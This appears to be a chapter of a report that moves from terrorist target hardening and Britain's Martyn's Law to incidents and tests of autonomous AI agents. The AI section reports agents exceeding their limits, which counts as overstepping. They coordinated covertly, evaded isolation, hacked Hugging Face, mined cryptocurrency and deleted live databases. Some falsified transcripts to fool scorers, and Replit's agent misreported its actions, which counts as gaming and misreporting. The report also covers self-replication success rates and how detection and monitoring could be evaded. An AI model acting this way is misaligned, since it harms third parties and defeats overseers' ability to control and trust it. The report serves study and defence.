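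Physical protection may also make the attacks that still occur deadlier. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* describes how Hsu and McDowall examined this possibility for protected targets using 31 years of terrorism data. In *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), a later study with Vásquez of attacks on American targets abroad, they found that the share of attacks that killed someone rose from 23% before October 2001 to about 64% afterward. Without Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was at war, the rise was only 18 percentage points.

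The share of attacks that are fatal can rise without any increase in the number of fatal attacks. Suppose 23 of 100 attacks were fatal before the change. If better security cut the total to 36 and 23 were still fatal, the share would rise from 23% to 64%. Hardening could have this effect just by discouraging people who would have done little damage. The share could also rise because attackers responded with more violent methods, and this figure alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

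Hardening can also make a target more attractive to a group that wants to show its strength. *Target Hardening and Terrorist Signaling* argues that this happened with aviation after September 11, when security became so burdensome that even a failed attack on a plane had symbolic value for al-Qaeda. Some lone actors also want notoriety, but one who mainly wants to kill has little reason to choose a target where he will probably fail.

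*Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism* (Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala, 2018) reviews ten years of research on preventing terrorism by reducing opportunities for it. It finds much support for the approach but calls for more studies that examine several factors at once. The evidence on crowded places is still scattered, and *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* (Marchment, Clemmow and Gill, 2025) sets out a plan for mapping it.

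Displacement cancels the benefit of a barrier only if blocked attackers kill as many people elsewhere, on average, as they would have killed at the first target. Suppose barriers block attacks that would each have killed six people. If half of the attackers give up and the rest kill an average of two people each elsewhere, the barriers still save five lives per blocked attack.

### Doors that held and streets left open

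On October 9, 2019, a far-right gunman tried to enter the synagogue in Halle, Germany, where about 50 people were marking Yom Kippur. No police were guarding it. The locked door kept him out, and he then killed a woman in the street and a man in a nearby kebab shop. The door probably saved many lives, but his guns, several of them homemade, jammed repeatedly, so nobody can say how many people he would have killed inside. The two deaths show that displacement to other targets can happen within minutes and a few hundred meters.

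On Yom Kippur in 2025, a man drove at people outside a synagogue in Manchester, England, and then attacked with a knife. Worshippers and staff held the doors shut until armed police shot him dead, about seven minutes after the first emergency call. Two worshippers died, including Adrian Daulby, who was hit by a police bullet while helping to keep the attacker out. The Independent Office for Police Conduct opened an inquiry into the police shooting. The doors kept the attacker away from a full congregation, but they could not protect the people outside and did not stop police gunfire.

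On December 20, 2024, a driver entered a Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany, through a gap in its barriers. He killed six people and injured hundreds, according to Staatskanzlei Sachsen-Anhalt's *Lebenslange Freiheitsstrafe nach Anschlag auf den Magdeburger Weihnachtsmarkt* (2026), the state government's statement on his life sentence. Qatar Tribune's *Magdeburg investigators focus on policing plan* reports that the state's interior ministry confirmed that one police vehicle was not where the police plan specified.

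The official report on the attack, published in June 2026, identified wider failures, including concrete blocks that officials had placed ad hoc, unclear responsibilities and missed warnings about the attacker, according to n-tv's *Weihnachtsmarkt-Tat* (2026). In October the authorities were investigating the company that ran the market over its protection, according to n-tv's *Behörden ermitteln gegen Magdeburger Weihnachtsmarktbetreiber* (2026). The authorities had recognized the danger but had not completed the protective measures, as with the street that officials had left open beside the Norwegian government building.

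New Orleans installed movable posts on Bourbon Street in 2017 after vehicle attacks in Europe, but they often malfunctioned. In 2019 the security consultancy Interfor International warned of a vehicle attack there and recommended fixing the posts. The city was replacing them when a man inspired by the Islamic State drove a pickup truck into the New Year's crowd on January 1, 2025. He got past a police car parked there as a substitute and killed 14 people.

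Even effective barriers protect only a limited area. When a driver attacked people leaving Berlin's Pride celebrations on July 25, 2026, police had put 254 guarded barrier elements around the rally, according to flyingpenguin (2026), the English version of Ottenheimer's analysis. The barriers held, but the driver struck just outside them as hundreds of thousands of people were going home. Ottenheimer reports one death and, by the federal interior minister's count, 29 injuries. Seven months earlier, Berlin's government had told a member of the city parliament that it could not state a general rule about who was responsible for keeping vehicles out. The barriers may have prevented a worse attack on the rally, but they protected only the area defined by a permit, which the crowd left on its way home.

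These cases are easier to interpret than cases of unread warnings, because a locked door or a concrete block has a direct physical effect. They still cannot show how often protection prevents attacks, because people who see a barrier and go home are never recorded. If someone sees a barrier and attacks somewhere else, the attack may be recorded without anyone knowing about the first target. A complete barrier would very probably have stopped the vehicles on the routes they took in Magdeburg and New Orleans, but it is much less certain whether the drivers would then have found another crowd.

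### Guns and chemicals

A person without accomplices still has to get a weapon, and buying one legally brings him into contact with a dealer or a licensing officer. The authorities did not stop any of the identified firearms plots in the CLAT database, which suggests that gun controls have to work before a plotter gets a gun. The database does not cover people who gave up because they could not get a gun.

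Much of the evidence on gun licensing comes from the United States. In a 2020 study, Daniel Webster and colleagues compared rates of fatal mass shootings across states and over time from 1984 to 2017. Laws that made buyers obtain a license, for example by applying in person or giving fingerprints, were associated with 56% fewer such shootings. Bans on large-capacity magazines were associated with 48% fewer. Background checks without a license had no clear effect. Most mass shooters act alone, so the results are relevant to lone actors, but few of these shootings were terrorism. States that adopt strict gun laws also differ from the rest in other ways.

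Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back hundreds of thousands of guns after a man shot dead 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years before the ban, and none in the 20 years after it. Skeptics point to New Zealand, which had looser laws but also no such shooting between 1997 and the Christchurch attack in 2019. The ban may therefore explain only part of the change in Australia.

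Licensing also depends on officials recognizing a dangerous applicant. New Zealand's police gave the Christchurch attacker a license after a weak check of his referees. In Australia, one of the two gunmen who killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025 owned his guns legally.

Controls on chemicals create a similar checkpoint for bomb-makers. EU rules in force since 2021 bar the general public from buying certain chemicals and require sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The European Commission concluded in 2017 that an earlier version had reduced the supply of such chemicals and increased reporting. That finding concerns access to materials, and it is unclear how many bombings the rules have prevented. In the cases already described, a supplier's report exposed Khalid Aldawsari, but Norway's security service did not examine Breivik's name in time after customs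 passed it on.

Weapon controls may push some attackers toward knives and vehicles, which almost anyone can get. Switching from a bomb to a knife will usually save lives, but switching to a truck may not, since a single driver killed 86 people in Nice in 2016. The controls are therefore more useful where crowds are also protected from vehicles.

### Britain's Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025

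Most countries leave the protection of public venues largely to their owners. Britain did too until Parliament passed the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act in April 2025. People call it Martyn's Law after Martyn Hett, one of the 22 people killed in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. His mother campaigned for the law, and the inquiry into the bombing had recommended a legal duty to protect the public.

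The law covers buildings such as shops, restaurants, theaters and places of worship where at least 200 people may be present at once. It also covers public events of 800 or more people that check tickets, payment or membership at the entrance. The Home Office's *Martyn's Law Factsheet* (2025) sets out the duties. The table uses the impact assessment's central cost estimates and assumed inspection rates, as reported in Professional Security's *Martyn's Law impact assessment*.

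| | Standard tier | Enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| People expected at once | 200 to 799 | 800 or more |
| Duties | Procedures for evacuating people, moving them to safety inside, locking doors and passing on information | The same, plus steps to make the site less vulnerable, such as monitoring, and a document explaining them to the regulator |
| Cost per site over ten years | £3,313 | £52,093 |
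| Share of sites inspected each year | 1% | 5% |

Venues in both tiers have to do only what is "reasonably practicable". The regulator, the Security Industry Authority, will be able to fine venues and restrict their use for serious or persistent breaches. At the assumed inspection rates, an inspector would visit a small venue about once every 100 years, so the law will depend mostly on voluntary compliance.

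None of this is in force yet, so there is no evidence on whether the law works. The government promised venues at least two years to prepare and published detailed guidance in April 2026. In *What Martyn's Law means for charities* (2026), Laura Gibb, who leads the regulator's work on the law, gives spring 2027 as the earliest start date.

Its rules would also have had limited relevance to most of the attacks described above. A Christmas market or street party that anyone can walk into is not a qualifying event. Gibb writes that places of worship will stay in the standard tier however large they are, so a synagogue will need a plan for locking its doors but won't have to install stronger ones. A congregation the size of Halle's would fall below the threshold altogether. The lockdown plan could still matter. People inside the Manchester synagogue survived partly because others closed the doors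 quickly.

The law's main critics were people who ran small venues. In the government's 2024 consultation, on a version that would have covered premises holding 100 or more people, 58% of respondents from premises holding 100 to 299 were at least somewhat concerned that the cost would affect their ability to keep operating. Among places of worship, the figure was 64%, and only 30% agreed that smaller venues should have a legal duty to prepare. Some feared that the paperwork would discourage volunteers. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2023), an official watchdog, had found that the assessment of an earlier draft did not deal adequately with small businesses.

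The government raised the threshold to 200 people, and the committee rated the revised assessment fit for purpose. The government refused to exempt small businesses as a category, arguing that terrorists could use an exemption to identify places where nobody had considered security. The threshold has the same drawback, because it leaves out about 750,000 of Britain's 928,000 public places. But without the threshold, the village halls and small churches that objected most would have had to comply.

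### Cost and the number of open targets

The impact assessment estimates that the law will cost about £1.8 billion over ten years, with a range of £0.6 billion to £4.9 billion. The range is wide partly because officials had to estimate venues' capacity from floor space and their existing security from a survey of 287 people. The only benefit they valued in money was a reduction in ordinary crime, worth £20 million. They did not quantify lives saved from terrorism because they could not predict future attacks.

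The assessment lists fifteen attacks since March 2017, seven of them on venues that might be covered, or about one a year. If that rate continued, a rough calculation puts the law's cost, £1.8 billion over ten years, at about £180 million for each attack it could affect. The five British attacks in 2017, which killed 36 people, had a direct cost of £196 million, or about £39 million each. At that average, the law would not pay for itself even if it prevented all the direct harm from every attack on a covered venue. The case for it has to include the wider effects of fear on the economy and people's lives, or the chance of preventing an unusually destructive attack.

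The same problem affects barriers at open events. Many German Christmas markets faced high security costs in 2025, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Magdeburg Christmas Market Opens Following Deadly 2024 Attack* (2025). Security measures can also cause deaths. Tighter airport screening after September 11 led some Americans to drive instead of fly, which probably resulted in more than 100 extra road deaths.

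Governments could concentrate protection on the places most likely to be attacked, but Slocombe and Monaghan (2025) point out that the existing frameworks for ranking targets have little evidence behind them. The targets attackers have repeatedly chosen are a simpler guide. Synagogues and mosques are a small fraction of public places but have suffered several of the deadliest lone attacks, so a strong door at one of them is much more likely to matter than the same door at an ordinary shop. Large street crowds also justify vehicle barriers, because one driver can kill so many people there.

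For the remaining hundreds of thousands of places, expensive protection against terrorism is hard to justify. Training staff to lock the doors and treat bleeding costs far less, and it is also useful in a fire, a robbery or an attack with no political motive.

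## What tests and incidents show about AI agents acting on their own

A person who attacks alone still needs a weapon and a way to reach the target. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. It runs on computers that somebody owns and can switch off. An agent would be self-sufficient if it could obtain its own computing power, money and access without human help.

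*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems operating outside human control, said that nobody had confirmed a real-world case. It came out on June 23, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have paid particular attention to whether an agent can copy itself to another computer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines without human supervision. The agent has to move its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and install both the software that runs the model and the "harness" that lets it use tools.

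The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the necessary skills separately. Its *RepliBench* is a set of 20 evaluations covering how an agent might obtain model weights, get computing power, install itself and stay running. One task requires the agent to buy computing power from a cloud company, and another requires it to pass the identity checks that financial services use. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had success rates above 60%.

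If an agent had to complete four stages in a row, with a 60% chance at each, it would finish all four only 13% of the time, so a 60% score on separate tasks does not mean that it would replicate in 60% of attempts. Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access. The tasks are also simplified versions of real ones, and a real agent would have to avoid detection throughout. AISI thought the 2025 models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or would try to.

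Pan and colleagues tested the whole process at once in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They gave agents direct access to the destination and asked them to copy themselves there. One freely available model succeeded in 70% of attempts.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required the agent to break into the destination machine first. They gave it the address of a machine running a deliberately vulnerable web application and told it to get in, install a model there and start it. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. Their published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column below includes them.

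| Model | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

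Success rates for the newer Claude and GPT models rose steeply in less than a year. The models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves, because their developers keep their weights private. The results therefore show how well they can install a model on a machine they have broken into, but not whether they could take their own weights from their developers.

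The Qwen models copied themselves. In the most striking run, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help before the researchers stopped it.

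The agents were still far from self-sufficient. Each target had a single, easy flaw and none of the defenses a company would normally have, and the agents knew where to find the flaw. The researchers also supplied the powerful processors that the copies needed. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable, a step they did not test. The agents also did not have to earn or spend money. The study suggests that the copying step is no longer the main difficulty, at least for models whose weights are public.

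A defender could look for large file transfers and heavy processor use, since the weights of the larger Qwen model take up about 119 gigabytes and a new copy uses a lot of processing power. But AI companies routinely move large models between machines, so these signs can have innocent explanations. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a security firm's 2024 report that Air and colleagues cite. An agent could therefore make many copies before anyone noticed the first, if it kept finding machines to use.

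In all these runs, the agents replicated because the researchers told them to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations by the end of 2025. In another study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to a computer cluster. Newer models may be more likely to exceed their instructions in other ways. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

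### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its public products use so it could see the models' full abilities.

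OpenAI reports that an internal research model, trained to be persistent and to collaborate, was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company sells, also took part. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got around both restrictions.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that could not be done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

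Agents had started leaving messages for one another two months earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. The messages went through a shared internal service, and by July 4 the agents were using it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, tightened access and rebuilt it, which also wiped the messages.

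OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, and by the evening of July 8 agents had set up a new channel, so wiping the messages had interrupted the exchange for only about four days. The agents behind the new channel came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old channel was in use. OpenAI believes models learned to seek out other agents from being trained to work in teams, and its monitoring tools later detected unauthorized communication increasing during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. If OpenAI is right, wiping the messages did not remove the tendency to communicate.

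The fullest account of what the agents said to one another is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

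The agents divided up the work. One of them gave out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of the total on the channel while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators chose at random had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents with little chance left of completing their own task agreed to experiments that would probably ruin it but would give the others useful information.

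Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. The experiments are the best evidence for this, because an agent working alone cannot sacrifice its run and then use what it learned. But this is a judgment, since nobody gave the same problem to a comparable set of isolated agents. The group was inefficient, because agents duplicated one another's work and some ignored requests to pause when they were getting in the way.

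On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' passwords or equivalent credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. The break-in began the next day. By then, more than 90% of the agents active on the channel were joining the attack soon after learning of it. Many runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended early on July 12, and activity fell sharply.

By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private collections of the company's code. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

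The agents attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

### How people noticed the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong before Hugging Face did.

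| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message channel, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 outage were unaware of the channel |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing OpenAI's internal network | Responders found the channel, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the outage | OpenAI took the service offline, then resumed testing on July 7 |
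| By July 16 | Hugging Face's anomaly detection flagged the intrusion | Hugging Face shut the intruder out and told the public |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual requests from accounts on OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI staff therefore saw the coordination weeks before the attack but did not grasp what it could lead to, much as the FBI misread Nidal Hasan's emails. On June 27 responders knew that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but this information did not reach the leaders who were dealing with the service's failure eight days later.

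Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. An AI system that sorts security alerts flagged a combination of signals that suggested a break-in. The company then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to help because the records were full of attack commands, so Hugging Face ran a freely available Chinese model on its own machines. When it published the disclosure on July 16, the company still did not know which model had attacked it.

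OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert on July 19 came from a different operation, in which agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's research systems. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The companies made the connection by comparing evidence, four days after the public disclosure and a week after the intrusion ended.

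OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that they were "attacking third-party HF using leaked token". But OpenAI made this judgment in hindsight, and it improved the monitors it used for its investigation after learning what to look for. Such monitoring also works only while agents keep writing down their plans.

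Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, apparently to deceive the scoring software rather than people. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI tools that often made mistakes. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

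OpenAI first described the agents' message channel at a security conference on August 5, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A technical report followed. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the report quotes almost none of the agents' or OpenAI employees' reasoning. The companion article on OpenAI's website does include excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The complaint about the employees is harder to answer, because nobody outside the company can judge why staff let the test continue on June 27 without knowing what they thought was happening.

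### Agents that acted alone

Other incidents involved a single agent acting alone. In a case that became widely known in early 2026, a coding agent called ROME used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. An Alibaba-linked team was training the agent when a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's servers. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. They found that the agent was responsible only when they compared the times of the alerts with their training records.

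Among these incidents, the ROME case comes closest to an agent acquiring resources for itself, since mining cryptocurrency produces money. But the agent mined on its developers' machines, and the developers described the mining as a side effect of training, in which a model tries many actions and learns from those that succeed. The case doesn't show that the agent had a use for the money or could have spent it.

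In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues write that the agent was assigned a routine bug and decided that the most efficient fix was to delete the live system and rebuild it. Amazon disputed this account of the cause when the story became public. It blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions, said the same thing could have happened with any tool, and stressed that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region. Amazon's explanation is compatible with the agent having chosen to delete the system, since broad permissions would only have made the deletion possible. An outage like this needs no special detection because the service visibly stops working.

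In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, even though the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The customer noticed the deletion and publicized it. The agent had also given a false account of its actions, so its own reports would have been an unreliable way to learn what had happened.

A firewall exposed the mining, and the outage and the lost data were obvious from their effects. None of these discoveries depended on linking the agent to an accomplice, and no accomplice existed. However, an agent that quietly used a small amount of spare computing power might never be noticed, so these known incidents cannot show how often agents acting alone escape detection.

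Stories about AI agents can also be wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) checked 253 incident reports against the most detailed sources available. It confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually on a number, a date or the name of a model. It could not confirm seven, and the sources contradicted the other two. One of these had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

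The researchers then rebuilt 96 of the incidents as offline simulations to test whether the reported cause could produce the harm. For the Replit case, they made one version of a software project in which running the routine tests would wipe the live database, and another in which the tests used a temporary copy. Current models destroyed the live data in about half of runs of the first version and in none of the 15 runs of the second. Across all simulations, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the cause. This is good evidence that many incidents were not freak events, though a simulation cannot reproduce everything about the original system.

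### What users report

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searches AI conversations that users have shared publicly for incidents such as the AI system deceiving the user or acting against the user's wishes. It identified 698 incidents in about 183,000 transcripts. Bollinger and colleagues, whose expert adviser works at the think tank, consider such transcripts one of the most promising sources for monitoring AI systems from outside the companies that make them.

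The figures amount to one incident in about 260 shared transcripts, but this is not an estimate of how often AI systems misbehave. People seldom publish uneventful conversations, so the rate across all conversations is probably much lower. But users can report only what they notice, so the figures leave out cases where an agent successfully deceived someone.

A transcript can also mislead. The user may have left out an earlier message asking the agent to behave badly, or may have invented the exchange to attract attention. Even a genuine transcript may not show what the agent did on the user's computer. Changes in the number of reports over time are also hard to interpret. If twice as many people use agents and each is twice as likely to share a bad experience, the number of reports will quadruple even if the agents haven't changed.

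Public reports are still useful because they come from real use, where agents encounter software and instructions that no laboratory has tested. They can reveal a kind of failure that researchers had not thought to look for. They are much less suitable for measuring how common such failures are, and would be a poor way to find an agent that had no user.

### Whether these agents were "rogue"

Fortune called the Hugging Face attack a "rogue AI incident", and many other people have used "rogue" for agents that cause harm. AI risk researchers often use the word more narrowly. Air and colleagues, for example, distinguish people who deliberately release a self-replicating agent from "rogue AI agents" that replicate on their own initiative. An agent that is still trying to complete its assignment may not be rogue in this narrower sense.

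Several commentators think the label "rogue" is misleading. Responding to a separate AISI test in which an agent tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems, Waseem Ahmed, an engineer at the company Secure, told SecurityBrief UK that "'AI went rogue' misses it." He argued that the agent had been told to solve a hard security problem and deceived others in pursuit of that goal. The testers had also turned off its safety filters. Dubach likewise argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the attack on Hugging Face does not make the agents a rogue AI.

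Ordinary carelessness better explains many of the other incidents. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm. In those cases, an agent did what its task required but missed a common hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Calling such an agent rogue suggests a hidden purpose and distracts from simple remedies, such as keeping the passwords for live systems out of its reach.

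The description fits the Hugging Face agents less well, because they did not overlook a hazard. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help the group. One agent wrote that they had "diverged" from the original challenge. Others refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical", so the assignment did not force any of them to attack. OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" in which agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

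An employee who burgles a competitor to meet a sales target is pursuing an assigned goal, but the employer hasn't authorized the burglary. It therefore seems fair to call the Hugging Face agents rogue if the word means only that they knowingly went beyond what people had allowed. The word would be wrong if it implied that they had a lasting purpose of their own or could survive without OpenAI. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded when the company's test runs ended.

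This also makes the incident only a partial example of loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human direction and is hard to bring back under it. The agents operated outside human direction for days. But once OpenAI understood what was happening, it reportedly shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on July 29.

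## Whether a self-sufficient AI agent would escape defenses built on coordination

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages that somebody could have read. A self-sufficient agent working alone would give defenders neither advantage. The fear that it would be the machine equivalent of a lone actor rests on an argument with three steps:

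1. Some defenses work by intercepting messages between agents, or between an agent and people who are helping it.
2. A self-sufficient agent needs neither other agents nor human helpers.
3. Those defenses would therefore miss it.

A self-sufficient AI agent would escape some defenses but not others. OpenAI's tools can detect unauthorized communication between agents, but an agent working alone would not produce any. A monitor that reads one agent's written reasoning works just as well without a second agent, and the firewall that exposed ROME's cryptocurrency mining didn't depend on one either.

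The second step is true by definition, but an agent without helpers may still deal with many people and companies. A cloud company that rents it a server is not an accomplice, just as the gun shop in Killeen was not Naser Jason Abdo's accomplice. Either could notice something odd and report it.

A self-sufficient AI agent would escape defenses built on coordination, as Bollinger and colleagues accept, but this conclusion doesn't extend to other kinds of defense. Threat analysts usually map a hacker's affiliations and communications, and an AI agent has none. At first, investigators can partly make up for this by asking which company built the model and who deployed it. Bollinger and colleagues also interviewed an expert who pointed out that human attackers often buy passwords or tools on criminal marketplaces, where investigators can look for them, while an agent could carry out every stage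 itself and leave no such trail.

### What an agent still needs from others

A working agent relies on several layers of hardware and services, most of which belong to somebody else.

| Need | Who might notice |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The cloud company, or the owner of a machine the agent has broken into |
| Access to a model | The company that runs the model, unless the agent has its own copy |
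| Accounts | Email, telephone and software services that check new users |
| Money | Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Network connections | Internet providers and the operators of sites the agent visits |

The running costs may be modest. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent would use about $75 worth of a commercial model's output a day, or about $27,000 a year.

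The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes an agent that had several of these needs at once. Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. To publish software, the agent needed an account with a public software library. The account required an email address, and getting one required a phone number. The agent tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then completed the registration another way. Its software stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the exercise.

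Several companies could have refused the agent, but the registration went through. Anthropic identified the incident when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, after the Hugging Face attack became public. An agent's dealings with others may therefore leave records that nobody examines in time, as Breivik's chemical order did.

The link model can give a rough estimate of the combined risk from these dealings. Suppose that an agent has 20 of them, and that each time the other party has an independent 5% chance of noticing something wrong. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A group of 21 plotters would face the same risk if they were connected by the minimum of 20 links.

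In practice, the chance varies between dealings. Paying a monthly bill attracts little attention, while an identity check may attract a lot. If two of the 20 dealings have a 45% chance each, and the other 18 have chances low enough to keep the average at 5%, the overall chance rises to 73%.

The chances aren't independent either, which matters more. Suppose each company has a one-in-ten chance of screening its customers carefully. A careful company has a 50% chance of noticing each dealing, and a careless one notices nothing. The average is still 5% per dealing, but the chance that any company notices the agent now depends on how many companies it uses.

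| Companies | Dealings with each | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 4 | 39% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% |

An agent that gets everything from one company will probably go unnoticed, because that company is probably careless. But if the company starts screening carefully, the chance of detection rises from 10% to almost 100%. When a few companies supply most agents, detection depends heavily on how well those companies screen.

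An agent's exposure also grows with time. It has to keep paying for computing power or keep control of machines it has broken into, whereas someone who has bought a knife needs nothing more from the shop. In the simple version of the model, doubling the number of dealings from 20 to 40 raises the chance of detection from 64% to 87%.

Some agents would hardly need to deal with outsiders. In one scenario that Bollinger and colleagues describe, a defense ministry gives an agent access to its supply systems, so the agent doesn't need to buy anything or break in anywhere. The agent gradually exceeds its instructions while offering plausible explanations. It is not self-sufficient, because the ministry pays for it and can switch it off, but the ministry may see no reason to do so. Bollinger and colleagues consider this the more urgent problem because agents already have the abilities it requires.

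### Watching the companies that run the models

Their study, conducted for the research organization Arcadia Impact and published in June 2026, draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety. It lists 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI system might leave and rates each for feasibility and value. Only two rate highly on both: transcripts that users publish, and output that goes far beyond what a task requires.

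To detect agents that operate outside their developer's systems, the study relies most on the few companies that run frontier models. A cybersecurity director told the researchers that such a model needs at least eight to 16 specialized processors, and that some designs need 72 or more. Most agents therefore have to send each step of their reasoning to a model in a provider's data center. The director called monitoring that traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

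That is one expert's judgment, and Bollinger and colleagues rate the method's feasibility as only medium. An outside observer can see that a machine has contacted a provider, but huge numbers of ordinary developers' machines do the same. The provider can see much more, including who holds the account and how much they use. It may also have the content, although some providers let business customers switch off logging. The method therefore depends on providers either monitoring use themselves or sharing what they know. One interviewee thought that companies were "deeply unlikely" to share such data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

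Outsiders can see less of what an agent does as more of it runs on private hardware. If the agent's software runs on a local machine but its reasoning happens in a provider's data center, the requests between them remain visible. An agent with its own copy of a model sends no such requests, and Bollinger and colleagues estimate that it leaves almost no traces outsiders can see. The people it deals with may then be the only ones who can report it.

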